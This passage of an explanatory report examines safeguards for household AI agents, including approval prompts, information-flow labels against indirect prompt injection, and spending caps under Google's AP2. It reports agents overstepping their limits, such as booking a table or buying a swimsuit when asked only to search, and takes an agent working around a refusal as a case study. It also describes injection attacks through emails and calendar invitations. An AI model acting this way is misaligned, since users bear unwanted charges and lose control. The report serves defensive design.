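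Some people turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on people's files and found that the user's review had played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking, often because it would otherwise have asked hundreds of times per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a program called "setup" doesn't show which files the program will delete. Household prompts are easier to judge, since "unlock the front door" is much easier to understand than a line of code.

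Software that learns from repeated approvals also has to account for fatigue. Salerno and colleagues warn that someone who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or in a hurry, so the agent shouldn't treat those approvals as a lasting preference. This is a problem for predictors like the one Wu and colleagues built. Their participants answered 20 questions after thinking about privacy, so their answers were probably more considered than a user's fiftieth approval of the week.

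A refusal can be just as hard to interpret. After one practitioner turned down several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued the task another way. This can help, as when an agent finishes a task without the private file it asked for. But if Ana refuses to let the agent unlock the front door for a courier, she doesn't want it to open the garage instead. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. In a home, the safer default is for a refusal to cover every way of reaching the same result.

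### Asking often or asking less

Yan's results favor asking often. The group asked to approve every action blocked the most overreach, and each decision took only about eight seconds. Asking before every action also requires no predictions, categories or trust in a reviewer. It may be the best choice for Ana if she uses her agent for a few errands a week.

The argument weakens as the agent does more. Approving 100 actions a day at eight seconds each would take Ana 13 minutes, and she couldn't approve any while asleep or driving. Yan's participants saw 18 prompts once, so the study provides little evidence of how they would have treated the thousandth. The developers' accounts suggest that attention fades, and people who give up and turn off the prompts lose all the protection.

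Showing people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily make them pay more attention. The group with the reviewer saw only 10 prompts, seven of which concerned overreach, and approved slightly more overreach than the group that saw 18. Clear wording wasn't enough either. Every prompt in the study described the action in plain language, along with the data, recipient or amount, but didn't indicate that the user had never asked for the action. Including that information and explaining whether the user could undo the action might lead to better decisions, but this still needs testing.

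*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of involving users in permission decisions across three scenarios. User input could make the agent considerably safer, and AI assistance could reduce users' effort, but no design was best in every situation. The users were simulated, so the results depend on assumptions about how people behave. Still, they support involving users in different ways for different actions.

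*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys research and products and reaches a similar view. Of the ways to reduce prompt fatigue, only screening actions by risk seemed likely to combine few prompts with strong security. In May 2026, the survey found no product that used this method. OpenAI now has a setting close to it, which allows only low-risk actions.

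The strongest case for having the agent ask less is that a tired person has fewer decisions to make, provided that rules settle the others correctly. In Yan's study, overreach actions failed every time under a "never" rule but succeeded two times in three under an "ask" rule. "Ask" is therefore a much weaker safeguard than it sounds. It suits actions that people expect to approve sometimes, such as messages to new people, but is a poor choice for actions they can already rule out.

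Yan suggests ways to make this choice easier. Before someone chooses "ask", the product could show example prompts and estimate how many to expect. If Ana keeps approving messages to Jo, it could suggest a rule that covers only Jo, which she would have to confirm. For actions she can undo, the agent could announce the action and wait a few seconds so she can cancel. This would suit turning off the heating in an empty room, but not unlocking a door, since she might not be looking at her phone.

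### The requirement for asking

The agent should carry out harmless, reversible actions without asking, and ordinary program code should block the actions the household has ruled out. For everything else, including actions no rule covers, the agent should ask the person whose data, money or home the action affects. The prompt should explain in plain language what the action will do, whether it goes beyond the request and whether the person can undo it. If nobody answers, the agent should not act. Each approval should cover only the action in the prompt, and repeated approvals should become a rule only if the person agrees.

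There is good evidence that prompts alone are a weak safeguard. People approved overreach in one controlled experiment, trusted flawed plans in another, and described their own inattention in interviews and surveys. The evidence for this mix of rules and prompts is thinner, since it comes from one simulated day and from reasoning about consequences. Nobody has yet tested the mix over months in real homes.

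Ana's agent can adjust the lamps, keep the heating within the agreed range and message Jo about cleaning days without asking. It never unlocks the door at night or reads bank records. It asks before it unlocks the door by day, writes to anyone new or deletes something permanently. If Ana finds she has approved the last 20 prompts without reading them, she should replace some of those prompts with firmer rules.

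## Controlling what information the agent acts on and passes on

When the agent asks Ana to approve extending Jo's door code to Thursday, she sees the same prompt whether the request came from Jo or from a stranger using her name. To answer well, Ana needs to know where the agent got the information and where the agent will send it.

Researchers distinguish secrecy violations from integrity violations. A secrecy violation sends private information to a wider audience than the person intended, as when the agent tells a neighborhood group that Ana's family is away until Sunday. An integrity violation lets an untrusted source influence something important, as when a stranger's email leads the agent to extend a door code. A secrecy violation can happen without an attacker. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse gave a buyer a seller's home address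 and arranged a pickup without the seller's knowledge.

### Labels on 19,323 IFTTT recipes

Automation rules can fail in both ways too. In *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite*, Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues (2017) examined 19,323 different IFTTT rules, then called recipes, that people had shared publicly by May 2016. They gave every trigger and action one or more secrecy labels (who could know about it) and integrity labels (who could cause it). The secrecy labels ranged from private to public, with people nearby and limited online groups in between. The integrity labels ranged from things only the user could do to things anyone could do.

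A recipe counted as unsafe if it moved information from a more private place to a less private one, or let a less trusted source control a more trusted action. One recipe published every new phone photo on Flickr, so it could publish a photo of a passport. Another turned a smart switch on and off whenever anyone posted an Instagram photo from the area, which let strangers control whatever was plugged in.

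By this test, 49.9 percent of the recipes were unsafe. About 23 percent had only an integrity violation, 17 percent only a secrecy violation, and 10 percent both. Some cases depended on settings the researchers couldn't see, such as whether a Google Drive folder was private. When they counted only recipes that were unsafe regardless of these settings, the share fell to 37 percent.

The labels also flagged many harmless recipes. The most common integrity violation let a reputable source, such as the *New York Times* website, trigger an action in the user's home or on their phone. Two researchers examined a random sample of the flagged recipes by hand and found no realistic harm in just over a third. About a tenth could contribute to physical harm. For example, a recipe that turns off the lights when the last person leaves also shows a burglar that the house is empty.

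Information can also pass through several rules. In *Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms*, Wang, Datta and colleagues (2019) simulated sets of rules based on how often people had installed 315,393 IFTTT applets. In 66 percent of the sets, at least two rules could interact in a risky way, for example by bypassing each other's conditions. In the chain that links Ana's heating to the window, anyone who can turn up the heating can also open the window.

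### What 28 people's rules did in practice

Neither study could show how people used these rules. For *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?* (2020), Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues collected all 732 applets that 28 people had installed and asked those people how they used them. Some applets did several things, so the researchers analyzed them as 743 rules. An automatic analysis with updated labels flagged 57 percent of the rules.

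The researchers then considered what each kind of rule did, using the titles people had given their applets and their answers to the survey. They concluded that only about 3 percent of all the rules posed a realistic secrecy risk and 8.6 percent a serious integrity risk. The labels had overestimated the danger for several reasons:

| Why the labels flagged a rule | Why the risk was usually small |
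|---|---|
| It copied private information to an online file | Everyone asked about such a file said they shared it with nobody |
| Someone else could set off its action | The action only wrote to a log or notified the user, as in 64 percent of the rules flagged for integrity |
| It sent an email | The email usually went to the user |
| A private voice command turned on a light that neighbors could see | An ordinary light switch reveals just as much |
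| A shop or weather service controlled the trigger | The company had no reason to target the household |

Even if no rule had both kinds of risk, only about a fifth of the rules the labels flagged would be risky. If a program had warned people about every flagged rule, about four in five of its warnings would have been false alarms, and people would probably have learned to ignore it.

Warnings should depend on what an action can do, as well as its source and destination. Some rules that deserved attention controlled a waffle iron, a garden sprinkler and an outdoor alarm that anyone might disarm by shouting a phrase. Cobb and colleagues suggest that broad categories such as "home security" may produce clearer warnings than finely graded labels. A personal agent could also check a folder's sharing settings before warning about it, instead of assuming other people can open it.

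The labels also missed some risks. The researchers found 162 rules that were especially likely to respond to other people's actions, such as locking a door, and could therefore record the movements of family members or neighbors. The analysis had marked 53 of these rules as safe. The problems participants described also had little to do with secrecy or integrity. For example, one person's front door unlocked while they were at Disneyland because IFTTT wrongly placed them at home.

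The percentages come from a small group of home-automation enthusiasts, 27 of them men, and people who had bad experiences with IFTTT may have stopped using it before the study. The researchers also had to treat some rules as risky because they couldn't inspect the other automations those rules started. The reasons for the false alarms are more likely to apply elsewhere than the exact percentages.

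### Why agents are more exposed than rules

The low risk of IFTTT rules doesn't extend to personal agents. A stranger who can trigger a rule controls only whether and when one fixed action happens. An agent reads the stranger's words and then chooses among all its tools, so the stranger can also influence which actions it takes.

Every email, web page or invitation that an agent reads is therefore a possible source of instructions. A language model receives the user's request and the outside text in one stream, so it may treat a sentence in an email as a request from Ana. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) showed that text in a calendar invitation can make an AI assistant operate devices in a home.

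AI companies train models to ignore such instructions and use other models to filter them out. These measures help, but they can't guarantee safety. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attackers got past at least a dozen defenses of this kind.

A message can also do harm without containing an instruction. If a forged email says that Jo is coming on Thursday, the agent may believe it and extend her door code. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, concludes that unsafe behavior can come from influence as well as content. In this example, the word "Thursday" is harmless in itself but can affect when Jo's code opens the door.

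### Following one message through the checks

Information-flow control labels information when it enters a system, tracks what depends on it, and checks the labels before the system acts. Suppose Jo's message to Ben about coming on Thursday mentions her son's hospital appointment and also gives a new bank account number. Ana tells the agent to sort out the cleaning.

1. Ordinary code labels the message when the agent's program fetches it. The message is untrusted because someone else could be writing in Jo's name. Its permitted readers are Ana, Ben and Jo.
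2. The program replaces the text with a placeholder, so the main model knows that a message exists but can't read it. A separate model, which has no tools, reads the text and answers questions such as "Which day does Jo want?"
3. The answer, "Thursday", gets the same labels as the message, and so does anything else made from it. If the main model needs to read the message itself, the program treats everything that model does afterwards as untrusted.
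4. Before each action, fixed enforcement compares the labels with the rule for that action. If they don't satisfy the rule, the program blocks the action or asks a person.

Two rules cover most actions. An action with real consequences, such as changing a lock or making a payment, may run without approval only if nothing untrusted influenced it. Information may go only to its permitted readers, unless the decision to send it depended entirely on trusted sources. This exception lets Ana tell the agent to send the Wi-Fi password to a guest.

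When the agent combines two pieces of information, the result is trusted only if both pieces are. If *R*(*x*) is the set of people who may read *x*, then anything made from *x* and *y* has the readers

*R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*)

where ∩ means the people in both sets. Jo's message has the readers Ana, Ben and Jo, while Ana's calendar has only Ana and Ben. Only Ana and Ben may therefore read a reply that draws on both.

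| The agent tries to | What the code finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tell Ana that Jo prefers Thursday | Ana is a permitted reader | Goes ahead |
| Make Jo's door code work on Thursday | The day came from an untrusted message | Asks |
| Send Jo's pay to the new account | The account number came from an untrusted message | Asks |
| Tell a neighbor about the hospital appointment | The neighbor is not a permitted reader | Blocks |
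| Tell Jo that Thursday at 9:00 is free | The reply draws on Ana's calendar, which Jo may not read | Asks |

The payment shows why the prompt should name the source. If Ana sees only "Pay Jo $80?", she will probably approve it. If she also sees that the account number is new and came from an email, she has a reason to phone Jo first.

### Labels that spread too far

The prompt about Thursday at 9:00 is unnecessary, since Ana would happily tell Jo that the time is free. The code stops the reply because it tracks where the information came from but not how much of the calendar the reply reveals. As the agent works, more and more of its information gets labeled untrusted or private, which researchers call label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that labels become useless if every piece of data ends up with all of them. It also points out that agents sometimes need to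 follow outside text. If Ana asks the agent to fix a thermostat error, for example, it should be able to follow the manufacturer's instructions.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested whether a better arrangement of agents could prevent label creep. Without using a language model, they simulated thousands of tasks divided among several agents and measured how many tool calls ended up with a sensitive label. Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly instead of through intermediaries, when there were more agents, and when only a few of them had the sensitive tools.

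A household could apply this by having one agent read the mail and another control the devices, with only short requests passing between them. But linking every pair of agents takes 10 links for five agents and 190 for 20, and the system has to monitor each link. Even the best arrangement didn't stop the labels from spreading, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need safe ways to remove labels. Their measure counts labeled tool calls rather than failed tasks, so it can't show how often Ana's errands would fail.

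Prudentia, the design by Kolluri and colleagues, lets the user remove a message's untrusted label by vouching for it. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. Ana could phone Jo, confirm the message and let the agent do the rest. But she might confirm only the day, and the agent would then trust the bank account number as well. A safer version would let her vouch for the day and the account number separately.

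Prudentia has no equivalent for private information. The researchers left it out because whether information should be shared depends on the situation, and a person can judge that better for a specific action. Ana may want the agent to give her address to a courier but not to someone buying her old bicycle.

Most people couldn't set all these labels themselves, and current designs rarely let them. In the designs Michael and Roesner surveyed that used security labels, people could often label their own request but not outside data or tools. The household therefore depends on the product to label an email or a web page correctly.

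### What the protection costs

Early versions of this protection made agents much less useful. Kolluri and colleagues report that it reduced task completion by up to 30 percent on the AgentDojo benchmark. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes AgentDojo as a set of 97 everyday tasks, including bookings, messages and payments. Later designs reduce usefulness less. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes one that completed roughly twice as many of AgentDojo's messaging tasks as CaMeL, an earlier design, when both enforced security policies.

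The most current figures come from Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, which applies information-flow control to agents that use a web browser. They built 28 linked websites, including a shop and a social network, and gave five models 56 ordinary tasks. The models completed these shares, averaged over five runs:

| Model | Without protection | With SPIDES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91 percent | 86 percent |
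| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 percent | 82 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88 percent | 77 percent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69 percent | 69 percent |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 percent | 67 percent |

Three models lost 5 to 11 percentage points. The two Opus models lost nothing, partly because SPIDES hid passwords and phishing messages from the main model, so their provider's safety filters refused fewer tasks. SPIDES also roughly doubled the cost of running a task, to between $0.37 and $1.42.

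In return, SPIDES blocked all 56 attacks on every model, while more than half succeeded against the unprotected agents. The researchers assumed the worst case, in which an attacker controls the output of any model that reads the attacker's text. Real models resist many such attacks, so the rates for unprotected agents are higher than they would be in ordinary use. The assumption also makes the SPIDES result more convincing, because the protection doesn't depend on the model recognizing an attack.

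UCM, another design in the test, shows why the tracking must continue after the first step. It hid untrusted text from the main model but let the model see short answers about that text, such as a number. It stopped every attack that used instructions, but 43 to 63 percent of attacks that used false data succeeded, depending on the model. The test included only six false-data attacks, so these rates are rough.

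The completion rates for SPIDES also depend on how people answer approval requests. Zverev and colleagues approved every request during the ordinary tasks, and the agents needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. At five errands a day, Ana would get about nine prompts. For the attacks, they assumed a person who could always tell a dangerous request from a safe one. Yan's participants approved about half of the overreach they were asked about, so a real household would probably let some attacks through.

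SPIDES also relies on website owners to label the parts of their pages. If the owner of a trusted site forgets to label a customer's review, the agent treats the review as trusted. The labels can't always distinguish between people on the same site, so private information could still reach the wrong person.

Homes may be easier to protect than websites because a command to a lock has a known effect and an email arrives with information about its sender. A click in a browser might follow a link or delete an account, and the agent's program can't always determine which. *SPIDES* didn't test home devices, however, so nobody has measured how well information-flow control would work in a household. The method also can't correct a model's own mistakes, such as picking the wrong door.

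### The requirement for information

The agent's program should label all information the agent reads with its source and who may see it, and keep those labels on anything that depends on that information. If an action would let untrusted information affect a lock or a payment, or let private information reach someone not permitted to see it, ordinary code should block the action or ask the user first. The question should name the source of the information and the person who would receive it. Harmless actions, such as adding a line to a private log, should not cause a warning.

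There is good evidence that these controls can stop attacks, but it comes from benchmarks and depends on correct labels. The studies of IFTTT rules give good reason to limit warnings to actions that could do harm, although the figures for real use come from only 28 people.

In Ana's household, the agent can read Jo's message and tell Ana which day Jo wants. It asks before changing the door code, and the prompt shows that the request came from an email. It uses a bank account number from a message only after Ana has confirmed the number by phone. It shares Jo's reason for changing the day only with Ana and Ben.

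## Setting limits on purchases

Confirming Jo's bank account number helps get her pay to the right person, but it doesn't limit what the agent can spend elsewhere. An agent signed in to Ana and Ben's shopping account, which has a saved card, can order anything the shop sells, up to the card's limit.

### Three ways for an agent to pay

With a stored card, the agent signs in to the shop or presents an access token, then checks out as Ana would. The shop can't tell whether she wanted the order. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, using a token the user approved weeks earlier. The shop, the agent's provider and the payment service may all have accurate records, but those records don't connect the charge to the instruction.

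A wallet, such as Amazon's for Alexa+, stores payment details for use with different sellers. Paying by voice is quick, but someone other than the account holder may be speaking.

A signed authorization states what the agent may buy and for how much, and the companies involved in the sale check the order against it. Google announced one such system, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. More than 60 firms supported the launch, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards.

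### A purchase under AP2

AP2 calls its signed authorizations mandates. A checkout mandate, which goes to the shop, covers what the agent may buy. A payment mandate, which goes to the companies that handle the payment, covers the amount, the seller and the card. A mandate is open while it only sets conditions, and closed once it refers to one finished order.

Suppose Ana is about to board a plane and wants the agent to buy one bag of cat food, from either of two brands, for up to $40. AP2's *Flow Examples* describes a purchase like this, in which the user is absent:

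1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate containing Ana's conditions.
2. A separate approval screen shows her the conditions. She confirms them, for example with her fingerprint, and the screen's software signs both mandates. The signed mandates include a code that ties them to her agent, so nobody else can use them.
3. Ana leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a record of the items and the price.
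4. The agent signs two closed mandates for this order and links them to the shop's record and to Ana's open mandates.
5. The company that holds her card details checks the payment mandates and issues a payment token for the purchase.
6. The shop checks that the cart hasn't changed and that it meets Ana's conditions.
7. The shop's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this order. Signed receipts then go back to the agent.

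If Ana is available, she can approve the finished order instead, so the agent doesn't need open mandates. A shop can also ask for her approval when it can't tell whether an order meets her conditions.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary program code to do all this checking and forbids the use of a language model in the approval screen. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, its designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat the agent itself as a possible attacker. If a web page persuades the agent to choose the more expensive brand, the agent still can't spend more than $40.

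However, the mandate protects Ana only if its conditions are correct, and the agent drafts them. If the agent mistakenly writes "four bags", Ana has to notice the error on the approval screen, and people often approve flawed requests.

AP2 also relies partly on the agent to prevent duplicate orders. The agent must not sign a second order under the same mandate unless it has a receipt rejecting the first, but the payment companies may choose whether to refuse duplicates. Ana would be safer with a company that always refuses them.

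The documentation defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50, which looks like dollars. A company that confused cents with dollars could turn a $40 limit into $4,000.

### Purchases nobody asked for

Forbes reported in August 2026 that the investor Jason Yeh had asked Instinct, a personal agent, to find open dinner reservations. Instinct booked a table instead, which left Yeh with a $200 cancellation fee (Vogel, *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, 2026).

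In a similar case, Annika Benning wanted only to find a replacement for a returned swimsuit. The agent ordered one without the usual confirmation and paid with money from the refund, according to InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026). InternetUA credits another Ukrainian site, iTechua, so the account is at best second-hand.

Matt Smith, who works at an investment firm, described a different kind of mistake on X in November 2026. He gave an agent a photo of a shopping list and received 72 eggs that weren't on it. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the agent's reply that it had put the eggs in a cart that Smith then checked out. If that is right, Smith had the chance to stop the order and missed the eggs.

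Agents can also agree to bad prices. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported on an AI agent that ran a small shop in its newsroom. Journalists talked it into giving away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The journalists were trying to fool the agent, and a seller negotiating with Ana's agent would also have a motive to do so.

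These cases can't show how often agents buy the wrong thing. But Yeh and Benning each asked an agent to find something, and the agent went on to make a booking or purchase. Permission to search should therefore be separate from permission to pay.

### When children did the shopping

Parents had a similar problem with phone apps. After a parent entered a password to approve one purchase on an Apple device, a child could keep buying for 15 minutes without it, and many parents didn't know this. In 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million to settle a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC also required Apple to get express, informed consent before charging for items in apps, and to let people withdraw their consent to future charges. Google settled a similar case the same year for at least $19 million, and in 2016 a federal court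 found that Amazon had also charged parents without their consent.

Voice assistants made it even easier to buy something by accident. In January 2017, news outlets reported that a six-year-old in Texas had ordered a dollhouse and cookies through an Amazon Echo. Amazon's settings let people turn off voice purchasing or require a spoken code, but parents had to know about these options.

The 15-minute window, like the old access token in the shirt example, let one approval cover later purchases that the person hadn't considered. An agent can make far more purchases in 15 minutes than a child can.

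### Who pays for the wrong item

Banks generally treat a purchase as authorized if the customer let the agent act, even if the agent chose the wrong item, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (November 2026). The article compares letting an agent act to handing someone a credit card, and names American Express as the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect AI purchases. Its main source is the head of an identity-verification company, not a court ruling, but US payment rules also support treating these purchases as authorized.

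Under Regulation Z, a US credit card holder is liable for at most $50 of unauthorized use. But use counts as unauthorized only if whoever used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. Under Regulation E, which covers debit cards and electronic transfers, payments by someone the customer gave access to generally don't count as unauthorized until the customer tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. If Ana withdraws her agent's access, she should therefore also tell her bank.

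Under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive, a bank must refund a payment that the customer didn't consent to, and the customer usually bears no more than €50 of the loss. If Ana had signed a mandate that covered the order, she would struggle to show that she hadn't consented.

EU consumer law usually lets people cancel an online purchase within 14 days, so she could also send back the swimsuit, though she might have to pay the postage. The right doesn't cover food that spoils quickly, or hotel and restaurant bookings for a particular date, so it wouldn't help with the eggs or the table. US federal law has no general right to return online purchases.

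These rules apply less clearly when an agent ignores an instruction. The US rules refer to a "person" using the card and were written without software agents in mind. A bank can argue that Ana gave the agent authority by connecting her card. She can argue that "find, but do not buy" limited that authority, and her case would be stronger still if a stranger's email had caused the order. Vogel, a former US associate deputy attorney general, considers the meaning of authorization unsettled when software acts.

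Ana might also try to recover her money from the agent's provider. The provider's terms may warn that the agent makes mistakes and that users should check every booking. The law firm Morgan Lewis considers such warnings useful but less convincing when the company sells the product as a hands-free assistant (*AI Concierge Services*, 2026). Vogel notes that California no longer lets companies avoid civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but Ana would still have to show that the company was responsible for her loss.

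Better records would help with these disputes. AP2's signed mandates can show what Ana approved, but its specification leaves it to others to settle disputes. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to record their actions in real time. Fortune points out that the bill wouldn't expressly require records that link the original request to the final charge across different companies.

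### How much a cap can save

Since Ana may have to bear the loss herself, it makes sense to limit the loss in advance. Suppose she sets caps of $40 per purchase and $100 per week, and reviews the purchases once a week. The most that she can lose before anyone looks is $100. The agent could make two wrong purchases of $40, but a third could cost no more than $20. If her card has a $5,000 limit and nothing on it yet, the caps compare like this:

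| Caps | Largest single purchase | Most the agent can spend in a week |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| $40 per purchase | $40 | $5,000, in 125 purchases |
| $100 per week | $100 | $100 |
| Both | $40 | $100 |

The weekly cap limits the total, while the cap on each purchase stops the agent from using it all on one mistake.

The $100 cap should reset only when Ana finishes reviewing the agent's purchases. If it reset every Monday but she reviewed purchases on Thursdays, the agent could spend $100 on Sunday and another $100 on Monday before she looked.

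AP2 can do this with a budget that doesn't reset. If the agent has already spent *S* under a mandate, a new purchase of amount *A* can go through only if

*S* + *A* ≤ *B*

where *B* is the total budget. Ana could sign a mandate with a $100 budget, a $40 maximum per payment and an expiry date seven days away. After each review, she would sign a new one. She should choose AP2's "on demand" setting for repeat payments, because the "weekly" setting requires payments to be about a week apart.

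Signing again each week also protects Ana if she forgets to check. Vogel cites a public record by the security firm Manifold of 59 incidents involving AI agents, half of which took 70 days or more to be discovered. Not all of these involved purchases, but in 70 days an agent could spend $1,000 under a $100 weekly cap that renewed automatically, and only $100 if Ana had to renew the mandate and didn't.

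Where AP2 isn't available, Ana can use a separate bank account with a limited balance, as Kiplinger recommends. She should top the balance up to $100 each week rather than add $100, so that unspent money doesn't build up, and she should turn off any overdraft. However, debit cards in the United States generally give buyers weaker rights than credit cards in disputes over goods.

### Costs that a cap misses

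A cap applies to what the agent pays now, but a purchase can also commit Ana to paying later. A subscription at $15 a month would fall under the $40 cap but cost $180 over a year. The agent could start six in one week for $90, and together they would cost $1,080 a year. A free trial wouldn't count towards the cap, and it might not appear in Ana's weekly list of payments until it ended.

Non-refundable bookings can have the same effect. The agent might pay a $40 deposit on a holiday rental that commits Ana to another $600. This can happen even without a deposit, as with Yeh's table, where the $200 fee came from canceling a reservation. A separate account with a low balance might block a later charge, but Ana could still owe the money.

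A cap on a card also doesn't cover gift cards, loyalty points or store credit. Benning's agent paid from a refund, so a card cap might not have stopped it. The eggs could also have passed if the four cartons cost less than $40 in total. For groceries, a list of permitted items would protect better. AP2 lets a mandate name the acceptable items and their quantities, and the shop has to reject a cart containing anything extra. This would stop unrequested eggs unless the agent had added them to the mandate and Ana had approved it.

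For non-refundable bookings, Morgan Lewis suggests that a service ask the customer to confirm the destination, dates, number of travelers, total price and cancellation terms before it pays. The same approach would work for subscriptions if the prompt showed Ana the facts most likely to change her mind, which are the cost over a year and the last day to cancel.

### The requirement for purchases

An agent that is allowed to search for products should need separate permission to buy them. The bank, wallet or payment company should enforce a cap on each purchase and on total spending, and the total should reset only after someone has reviewed the purchases. The caps should include store credit and refunds. Subscriptions, free trials and non-refundable bookings should need approval whatever their upfront cost, and the approval request should show the full cost and the cancellation terms.

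The main case for caps is that they limit how much an agent can spend, however often it makes mistakes, provided the company enforces them correctly. The reported purchases are too few to show how common the problem is, but they show why caps need support from other rules. AP2's specification is good evidence that companies could check such limits automatically, but not that every shop will do so properly.

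Ana and Ben take their saved card off the shared shopping account and give the agent a separate account holding $100. The agent can buy groceries from a list they have approved, for up to $40 at a time. Mia can ask the kitchen speaker to add something to the list, but the speaker can't pay for it. On Sundays Ana and Ben go through the week's orders before either tops up the account.

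## Watching the agent, stopping it and undoing mistakes

Limits and approval prompts prevent many mistakes, but someone has to notice the ones that get through, find the cause and correct them. Ana and Ben can find a wrong purchase on Sunday because every order appears in a list, but a front door that stayed unlocked on Tuesday night leaves no such trace unless something recorded it.

### Repairing faulty automations

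Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, observed people going through this whole process. Thirty participants spent a total of 84 hours repairing automation rules in a simulated 3-D home with 162 devices. Each participant had five tasks, in which the rules were nearly right. They walked through daily routines until the fault appeared, then tried to fix it. Ten participants worked by hand, ten used one new tool, and ten used another.

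Working by hand, five of the ten fully solved the easiest task, which only required changing a time. No more than two fully solved any of the others. The researchers divided the process into four stages and identified 16 obstacles, some of which came up at more than one stage:

| Stage | Obstacles |
|---|---|
| Noticing the fault | Missing the circumstances; missing the wrong or absent action; losing track of the problem |
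| Finding the cause | Misunderstanding how a rule works; assuming that rules depend on each other |
| Writing a repair | Using features the system lacks; misjudging levels such as "brightness 3"; choosing the wrong device; overlooking how one device affects another |
| Checking the repair | Misreading it; misjudging its effect; the same confusion about single rules, links between rules, levels, devices and their effects on each other |

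The most damaging mistake was misunderstanding a single rule. This happened in 21 of the 50 sessions without tools, and all 21 failed. Often the participant had confused an event with a state, as Ana did with her lock rule. Others tried to cancel one rule with another. They added "at 22:00, close the blind" and expected the blind to stay closed all night, although another rule could still open it.

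Programming experience helped somewhat overall, but it also caused problems. Seven people, six of whom had programmed before, gave up on a garage-door task because they wanted the software to check the door in a loop, which the rules didn't support.

### Marking what should have happened

With the first tool, the user marks the mistakes and the software writes the repair. For Ana's front door, it would work like this:

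1. Ana selects the lock and says that it should lock in more situations.
2. The tool shows a timeline of the lock and related devices. Ana clicks on three nights when Ben came home late, at the moment he shut the door.
3. The software considers four kinds of repair: adding a condition to a rule, removing a condition, adding a rule and deleting a rule. It replays the recorded history with the details left blank, and a solver (a program that searches for values meeting a set of logical conditions) fills them in. A repair must fix at least 30 percent of the marked moments.
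4. Ana sees the best repairs, with a timeline of how each would have changed the past, and picks one.

The tool ranks repairs with the score

*F* − *C* − 0.25*E*

where *F* is the number of marked mistakes the repair fixes, *C* the number of other automatic actions it would have canceled, and *E* the number of extra actions it would have caused. Suppose one repair locks the door whenever it shuts after 22:00. It fixes all three nights and would have locked the door on two others, so it scores 2.5. A narrower rule that fixes two nights and changes nothing else scores 2.

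This score gives extra actions only a small penalty because people in early trials often accepted them, having forgotten to mark some mistakes. That makes sense for a lamp, but locking an extra door could shut Ana out while she takes out the trash. A household tool would need a higher penalty for locks.

The second tool infers when mistakes happened from what people do by hand. If someone closes a blind within a minute of it opening automatically, the tool treats the opening as unwanted. The user still chooses the device and the action to change.

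| Fault | Noticed at once? | Marking mistakes helped | Inferring them helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A light comes on when the room is bright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A blind opens when it is dark outside | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| A light comes on too late in winter | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| The garage door sometimes stays open | No | Yes | Unclear |
| The gate sometimes stays open at night | No | Yes | Unclear |

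"Yes" in the last two columns means a statistically significant improvement over working by hand. With only ten people per group, the tests could easily have missed smaller benefits.

Inference failed when nobody had been there to correct the mistake. In the gate task, for example, the second tool never proposed a correct repair. Nobody corrected the mistake with Ana's front door either, because the family was asleep. A personal agent that learns from corrections could likewise treat a night without complaints as evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

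Marking mistakes took about 11 minutes per task, compared with five by hand. Participants misread rules in 28 sessions with the first tool and 18 with the second, but in only one session without a tool, perhaps because people read rules less carefully when they haven't written them. Of the 100 sessions with a tool, there were ten in which participants rejected every correct repair they saw, and only nine in which they consulted the timeline of changed history.

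When an agent proposes a repair to Ana, it could describe one familiar case, such as "this would have locked the door at 22:31 on Tuesday", instead of offering a chart she probably won't open. Zhang and colleagues told participants in the simulation what the problem was and led them to it, so real homes are harder in that respect.

### Telling a fault from a break-in

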